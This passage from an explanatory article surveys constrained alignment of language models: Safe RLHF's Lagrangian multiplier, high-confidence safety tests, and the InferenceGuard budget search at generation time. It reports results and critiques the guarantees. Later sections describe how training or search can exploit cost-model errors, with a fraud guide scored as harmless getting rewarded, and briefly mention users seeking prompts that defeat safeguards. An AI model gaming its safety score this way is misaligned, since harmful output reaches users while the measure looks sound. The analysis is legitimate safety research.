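where a larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. Because scores can be negative, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Nine responses that score −2 and one that scores +10 have an average of −0.8, which satisfies the constraint with $d = 0$. The wheeled robot could never earn credit in this way by staying off the walls.

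Dai and colleagues used a Lagrangian penalty, with a multiplier that rises and falls as in the Safety Gym experiments, to train Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful before this training and 2.45% afterwards. In pairwise comparisons by human evaluators, its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. These results are dated, since they describe a weak model from 2023. The multiplier also doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the later rounds added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model.

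Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training with the reward $R - \nu C$, with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier.

This was a wider search than in most of the robot experiments, but the result is surprising in theory. RLHF normally subtracts a further term from the reward, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model and helps to keep its language natural. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that with this term the best policy for a multiplier $\lambda$ is

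$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. This removes the tie that made fixed penalties fail for the two-route robot. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes each route half the time and $\beta = 1$. Its best policy then takes the short route on 88% of trips at $\lambda = 0$, 50% at $\lambda = 20$ and 27% at $\lambda = 30$. If the designer tolerates touches on 5% of trips, a fixed penalty of 20 now gives exactly the right mixture.

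Some fixed weight should therefore match the multiplier in Safe RLHF once training has settled. That weight may lie between two of the seven values, or a changing weight may be easier to learn from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Limits on newer models

A policy that meets a limit on its training prompts may exceed it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end of training. The model answers prompts set aside for this purpose, and the algorithm accepts it only if

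$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ responses, $\tau$ is the limit and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 responses, a mean of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the left side is about −0.1, so the model passes a limit of 0. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. To make failure less likely, training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the same limit.

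With Llama-3.2-3B, this method met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF met the first three but missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, none of 30 runs produced an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, that is just enough to support a failure rate below 10%, the level the method is meant to guarantee.

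GPT-4 rated the new method's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29. That difference is close to what chance could produce, so the new method's advantage is clearer in the cost model's scores than in GPT-4's ratings.

Other successors change how the penalty works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images and divides the combined training signal by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from making the updates too big. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) needs two trained models instead of three and bounds how far the result can exceed the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

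### Enforcing a budget during generation

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leave the language model unchanged and constrain the text as the model writes it. Their method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a safety budget of $z_0 = 10$. After each token, it subtracts the cost $c_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

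With a discount factor of 0.999, a passage with a cost of 4 leaves a budget of about 6. A second passage with a cost of 7 exceeds that budget, so the search gives that version of the response a very bad score, however helpful it is. This budget applies to each response separately, whereas the limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average across responses.

The search generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. One version also has a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters, which predicts from the model's internal state whether the finished response will stay within budget. The critic was trained on five sampled responses to each training prompt. If no continuation looks safe, the search tries again and avoids tokens that failed in the same positions.

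Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. If exceeding the budget has infinite cost, any policy with a positive chance of exceeding it has infinite expected cost, so a policy with finite expected cost has zero probability of exceeding it. This assumes that such a policy exists and that the designer has found the optimal one. The argument also requires costs that are never negative, so that a policy can't return to within budget after exceeding it. Most of the average costs they report are negative, which doesn't fit this assumption.

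In practice, the search uses a large finite penalty and a limited number of samples. If the second attempt also fails, it continues with an unsafe candidate. The proof therefore doesn't cover the program as implemented, which exceeded the safety limit in some tests. The table shows results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard set of safety prompts. Dai and colleagues produced Beaver-v3 from Alpaca-7B through three rounds of Safe RLHF.

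| Method | Alpaca-7B: within budget | Alpaca-7B: reward | Alpaca-7B: seconds | Beaver-v3: within budget | Beaver-v3: reward | Beaver-v3: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Search with fixed penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Search with budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
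| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |
| Token-by-token search on cost alone | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |

On Alpaca-7B, the search with a fixed penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard without the critic (−1.02 against −0.63), but far fewer of its responses stayed within budget. A limit on average cost would therefore have favoured the method that exceeded the budget more often.

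The last row shows the same problem in a language model as the parked robot. Searching for low cost alone produced mostly safe scores but almost no reward, and the published samples are broken sentences that don't answer anything.

A penalty applied during training adds no generation time, but InferenceGuard with the critic took about 65 times as long as Alpaca-7B alone and 32 times as long as Beaver-v3 alone. At 70 extra seconds per response, a million responses generated one after another would take about 800 more days.

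*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the state of robots that follow written instructions. Its guarantee covers each decision separately and doesn't extend to a whole task.

The other, a 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, applies a penalty at generation. The language model writes 20 responses, and the method picks the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. To find $\lambda$, the researchers generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the smallest multiplier that met the limit on average cost. They describe this multiplier as a shadow price for harmfulness. For Llama-3.2-3B, the multiplier rose steeply as the limit tightened.

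| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None is enough | – |

No multiplier could meet the last limit because the method can only choose among responses the model has already written. The penalty is also soft, so if all 20 responses to a prompt are harmful, the user still receives one.

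### No physical model, and a learned cost

Text is easier to control than a robot in that adding a token has a perfectly predictable effect on the sentence, while wind or a wet floor can alter a robot's movement. But no physical law connects the sentence to harm. The drone's filter could calculate from speed and thrust whether the drone still had room to stop. InferenceGuard's critic has to estimate from examples whether a half-written answer will end within budget. Those examples show how the model usually continues, whereas a safe set depends on whether any safe continuation exists.

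Violations during training also matter less for a language model than for a real robot, because a harmful answer on a laboratory computer reaches only the people who label it. After release, however, users may deliberately look for prompts that defeat the safeguards, a problem that wind does not pose for a drone. Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The 2025 safety test by Chittepu and colleagues assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test.

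The larger problem is that all these guarantees hold relative to the cost model, much as a shield's guarantee holds relative to its model of the physics. Dai and colleagues report that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. It correctly predicted which of two responses people considered more harmful in 70.4% of comparisons. Crowdworkers often disagreed about safety themselves, with an agreement rate of 66.5%.

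An error in the cost model undermines both a penalty in training and a constraint enforced at generation. Suppose the cost model scores a polite, well-organised guide to fraud at −3, where negative scores mean harmless. With a multiplier of 0.6, the penalty becomes a bonus of 1.8 points, and training makes such answers more common. The multiplier doesn't correct the mistake, because these answers lower the measured average cost. A search that enforces a cost budget during generation also accepts the guide, because it uses the same score.

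Searching through many candidates can make rare scoring errors more likely to affect the output. If each of 128 harmful candidates has an independent 1% chance of being scored as safe, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be. If that candidate also appears the most helpful, the search will select it.

Some evidence points to such a gap between the score and the harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises the cost model in Safe RLHF for reacting to trigger words instead of meaning. In the 2026 experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, raising the multiplier improved the selected responses' scores on Dai and colleagues' cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed. They think GPT-4o-mini's ratings don't separate harmlessness from general quality, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models.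 That is plausible, but the selection may also have improved the score without making the text much less harmful, and only human labels could settle the question.

Using the same cost model in many studies makes its errors harder to notice. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the cost model that Dai and colleagues' project released to measure harm, and trains with a limit on that measure.

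### Two partial comparisons

No study appears to fairly compare a penalty in training with a constraint enforced at generation on the same model and data, though two come close.

Ji and colleagues report results for both treatments of Alpaca-7B on the same prompts. Safe RLHF alone kept 75.9% of responses within budget, InferenceGuard alone kept 91.0%, and the two together kept 100%. But InferenceGuard searched for responses that scored well on the same cost model that then graded them. Safe RLHF had trained the model to meet an average limit, not this budget. With Safe RLHF alone, the model answered in about a second. Human labels might rank the methods differently. Crowdworkers had judged only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, though on other prompts.

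The 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with its own penalty at generation, using the same base models and training data for both. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness for Llama-3.2-3B, as scored by both the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. Both methods apply a penalty and neither blocks a harmful response, so the two studies cannot be used to rank penalties against enforced constraints in language models.
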